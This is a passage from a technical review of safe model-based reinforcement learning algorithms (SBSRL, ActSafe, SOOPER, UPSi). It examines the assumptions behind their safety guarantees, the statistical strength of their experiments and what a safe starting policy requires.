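| 12 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |

The number of functions required grows exponentially with the number of coordinates because a single draw has to be close in every coordinate, and the probabilities of being close in each one multiply. A larger norm bound B makes it grow faster. With two coordinates, B = 2 requires 8,900 functions, and the B = 20 that Jagdt and colleagues used for their pendulum would require about 10¹⁷⁶.

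Assuming that φ stays at 2 is also generous. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, the noise is 0.1 and the machine has four coordinates. Keeping Δ at or below 1 then requires a ζ of 0.000005. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the probability that a draw lands within ζ of its mean at even one state is only about 0.000004. φ is therefore at least 12.4, and M is at least 9 × 10²².

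Vignola and colleagues use 30 sampled functions with GPs and five networks with ensembles. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case, which is fair because a policy is safe if one sampled function predicts a cost as high as the real one. That function doesn't need to resemble the real dynamics anywhere else.

A Bayesian calculation gives a more realistic estimate of how much safety a few samples provide. Suppose the real dynamics are a random draw from the same distribution as the M sampled functions. If a policy is fixed before sampling, the chance that its real cost exceeds all M sampled costs is 1/(M + 1), or 3 percent for 30 functions and 17 percent for five. SBSRL uses the sampled costs to choose its policy, which favours policies whose sampled costs happen to be too low, so the chance can be higher.

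A further theorem shows that SBSRL stops after finitely many episodes with a policy whose reward is within ε of the best policy connected to the starting one by a continuous path of safe policies. The theorem requires γ³ to grow more slowly than the amount of data. A Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 meets this condition for at most two inputs, which is too few for a pendulum, which has three.

### Tests with Gaussian processes

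Vignola and colleagues ran the GP version five times on each of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The cost was the pendulum's angular speed in the first task and the cart's distance from the centre in the second. SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode of both tasks and came close to the best possible reward. A variant that enforced the budget only on the GP's mean prediction exceeded it in both tasks.

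These runs did not follow the analysed algorithm exactly. They used only 30 functions, penalized excess cost instead of ruling it out, and treated the exploration threshold as a tunable setting. The main tests also drew a new random prediction at every time step, whereas the theorem requires each function to stay the same throughout. A separate comparison included the analysed scheme, which had no violations on either task.

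Drawing new functions from the updated GP before each episode caused a small violation on the cart-pole. The excess averaged 0.0057 on a budget of 1.5. The reported spread implies that all of it came from one of the five runs, in which the worst trajectory exceeded the budget by about 0.13.

### Tests with five networks

The ensemble version trains a critic network to estimate a policy's future cost separately for each of the five dynamics networks, and every estimate has to meet the budget. Vignola and colleagues call this version an empirical heuristic that the GP theorems do not cover. Nothing ensures that one of the five networks is close to the real dynamics, and all five can make the same wrong prediction.

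The experiments tested SBSRL on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL kept its estimated expected cost within budget throughout online training. A standard model-based method without safety margins exceeded the budget on some tasks. Averaging the five networks' cost estimates gave similar rewards but less reliable safety. On the cart-pole, using more than five networks left a larger margin below the budget and slightly reduced performance.

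Each run started from a model trained on recorded data, and the policy that produced those data may have been unsafe. The clean record therefore covers only what happened after the data were collected. If the 25 runs were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The true limit is probably higher, because the runs on each task shared one data set and five starting models.

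The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres. The car takes two commands, and its controller acts 60 times per second. To compensate for delays, the team gave the networks a window of five past measurements and commands. The resulting 45 inputs would be hard for a GP, but the car itself has only seven state coordinates.

The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. The team first recorded 25,000 time steps, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but slow policy. SBSRL then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. On average it improved the reward and stayed within budget, while the variant that used only the mean cost estimate had higher costs during training. Even three runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63 percent.

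The failures of the mean-only variants are better evidence for the method than the clean records are. A likely reason these variants fail is that searching for high reward tends to find policies whose cost the mean model underestimates. Requiring even five networks to agree removes some of those policies.

### Three related algorithms

ActSafe, SOOPER and UPSi keep the learner safe in other ways.

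| Algorithm | How it limits the learner | Assumption that carries the guarantee | Guarantee of the analysed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBSRL | The policy meets the budget under every sampled model | One sample is close to the real dynamics | Expected cost, in all episodes jointly |
| ActSafe | The policy meets the budget under the worst plausible model | The model is calibrated | Expected cost, in all episodes jointly |
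| SOOPER | A cautious policy takes over before the budget runs out | The model is calibrated and the cautious policy is safe | Expected cost, in all episodes jointly |
| UPSi | A filter changes actions that could lead to a violation | The ensemble is accurate wherever its members agree | A limit at every state |

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) maintains a set of safe policies, much as SafeOpt maintains a set of safe settings. A new policy joins the set if the worst-case cost of some policy already in it, plus a distance between the two policies, is within the budget. The distance depends on how much the two policies' actions differ, so it doesn't depend on the number of weights in a policy network.

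The distance is very strict, however. With 100 steps, costs of at most 1, noise of 0.1 and slope limits of 1, changing every action by an amount a adds about 100,000a to the predicted cost. A policy with a margin of 1 can therefore be used to certify only policies whose actions differ from its own by at most about 0.00001.

ActSafe spends its first episodes visiting the states where the model is most uncertain, regardless of reward, and then maximizes the reward. Vignola and colleagues compared it with SBSRL on the pendulum, running ActSafe with either three or five exploration episodes. SBSRL found a good policy sooner. It can collect reward in every episode because it explores only when the most rewarding policy would provide too little information.

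For larger problems, As and colleagues combine ActSafe with Dreamer, which learns a model of its surroundings from camera images. Vignola and colleagues note that such practical methods replace the worst-case calculation with heuristics and therefore lose the original guarantee. As and colleagues report "significantly fewer constraint violations" on two standard collections of simulated tasks, SafetyGym and RWRL. This result is useful but weaker than the theorem's guarantee, which covers every episode.

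Manuel Wendl, Yarden As and colleagues developed SOOPER in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy and keeps it as a fallback. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the cautious policy takes over after that action. Suppose the budget is 15 and the cost so far is 6. If the estimate is 7, the total is 13 and the learner's action goes ahead. If the estimate is 10, the total is 16 and the cautious policy takes control.

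The learner practises in a simulation based on its own model. A simulated episode ends when control would switch to the cautious policy, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can safely do better. Without these early endings, costs remained high on a cart-pole and a simulated race car.

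To make the cost estimate pessimistic, SOOPER adds the model's standard deviation at each step, multiplied by

$$\lambda = \bar c\,\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt p)\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

where c̄ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the limit on the kernel's prior variance, and η is the discount factor that gives later costs less weight. With four state coordinates, c̄ = 1, η = 0.99, β = 5 and noise of 0.1, λ is about 14,850. A standard deviation of only 0.001 at every step would then add 1,485 to the estimated cost of an episode, although the true cost cannot exceed 100. With any ordinary budget, the cautious policy would control the machine from the first step.

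In the experiments, λ is a tuned hyperparameter, and larger values made SOOPER stay within its budget more reliably. The theorem applies to any calibrated model, so the expected-cost guarantee could in principle hold for an ensemble if the ensemble is calibrated, λ is as large as the theorem requires, and the critic's estimates are accurate. The experiments support the method but do not show that these conditions hold.

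The theorem on SOOPER's performance bounds the total reward lost during learning by γ^3.5 √N over N episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, this bound grows faster than N even with a single input, so it does not show that the policy ever approaches the optimum.

SOOPER nevertheless has a good safety record. Its average safety cost stayed within the limit on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those of the training simulator, with five runs per task. It also met the limit on a cart-pole observed through three 64-by-64 images. Although those images contain 12,288 pixels, the system they show is again low-dimensional, and SOOPER used features from a vision network that the team had already trained.

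On the real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a cautious policy trained in a physics simulator and stayed within the safety budget over five runs. Five more runs with a policy trained on recorded driving were also safe. In simulation, random disturbances of up to 0.25, added to commands between −1 and 1, caused no safety violations, although the proof assumes Gaussian noise added to the state.

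UPSi, the predictive safety filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues, checks every action before the machine carries it out. It looks for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the learner's. At each planned step, an ellipsoid contains the states that the machine could reach. Every ellipsoid must stay within the safety limits and where the ensemble is certain, and the last must lie in a region where a controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

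The analysed filter widens each ellipsoid for noise and for the error from approximating the dynamics as linear. The version used for learning leaves out the approximation error and checks certainty only along the centre of the plan. It also permits small violations but penalises them heavily, and it estimates the final safe region from earlier plans. If the solver fails, the filter continues with its previous plan. Once that plan runs out, the machine carries out the learner's unfiltered action.

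Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees. They tested the simplified method on three simulated machines, with eight runs on each. In the table, an unsolved step is one where the solver found no valid plan. The earlier filter also uses an ensemble, but it does not check whether the ensemble's predictions are certain.

| Machine | State coordinates | Unsolved steps | Unsolved steps, earlier filter | Solver time per step |
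|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11 (0.04%) | 142 (0.56%) | 0.04 to 0.10 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 382 (0.75%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 0.27 to 1.7 s |
| Drone | 12 | 430 (0.42%) | 664 (0.65%) | 10 to 26 s |

UPSi had substantially fewer safety violations than the earlier filter and earned rewards similar to those of methods without a filter. For the drone, however, the team sized the ellipsoids to contain only 40 percent of the model's predicted distribution. Covering 99 percent would make them about 1.6 times as wide in every direction and leave less room for a valid plan. The solver would also need to be thousands of times faster to control a real drone.

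### Expected cost and limits at every state

An expected-cost budget is a reasonable limit for light contact with tyres, but not for a crash that destroys the machine. The SOOPER simulations estimated expected cost by averaging 128 episodes, so individual episodes could have exceeded the budget even if every average stayed within it.

If each unsafe step costs 1, a very small budget also limits the chance of any violation. For 75 episodes to be free of violations with 95 percent probability, the budget b has to be about 0.00067, and SBSRL's margin Δ must be even smaller. In the earlier example with four coordinates, this would reduce ζ to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and further increase the required number of functions. Confirming such a low failure rate by experiment would take about 4,500 episodes without a failure.

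SOOPER's switch responds to costs as they occur, which helps within an episode. After the switch, though, its guarantee again covers an average over what the cautious policy might encounter. UPSi's analysed version applies a limit at every state, but it must solve a planning problem before each action. Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. both list guarantees for individual states as future work.

### The safe starting policy

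All four algorithms need a safe way to begin. ActSafe needs at least one policy known to meet the budget. SBSRL has a stronger requirement, a policy that meets the budget with a margin under every dynamics function that the prior model and B allow. SOOPER's cautious policy must also be safe under every initially plausible model, and UPSi needs a controller that can keep the machine in a safe region while it collects the first data.

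This requirement is harder to meet when the initial model is less certain. A policy for a drone might have to tolerate errors in all twelve coordinates at once, and if the model is poor, no such policy may exist. A good simulator or a large set of recordings makes the requirement easier to meet, but the recordings must also be collected safely. UPSi's drone started with 65,536 recorded steps, and one SOOPER test in simulation used two million.

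A good starting policy also speeds up learning. In a simulated navigation task with a small target, SOOPER started from a policy trained on a larger target and learned to reach the small one. A learner trained from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes, even with the same cautious policy as a fallback. On a related task, SOOPER achieved good results with each of three cautious policies of differing quality, so the starting policy can perform poorly as long as it is safe.
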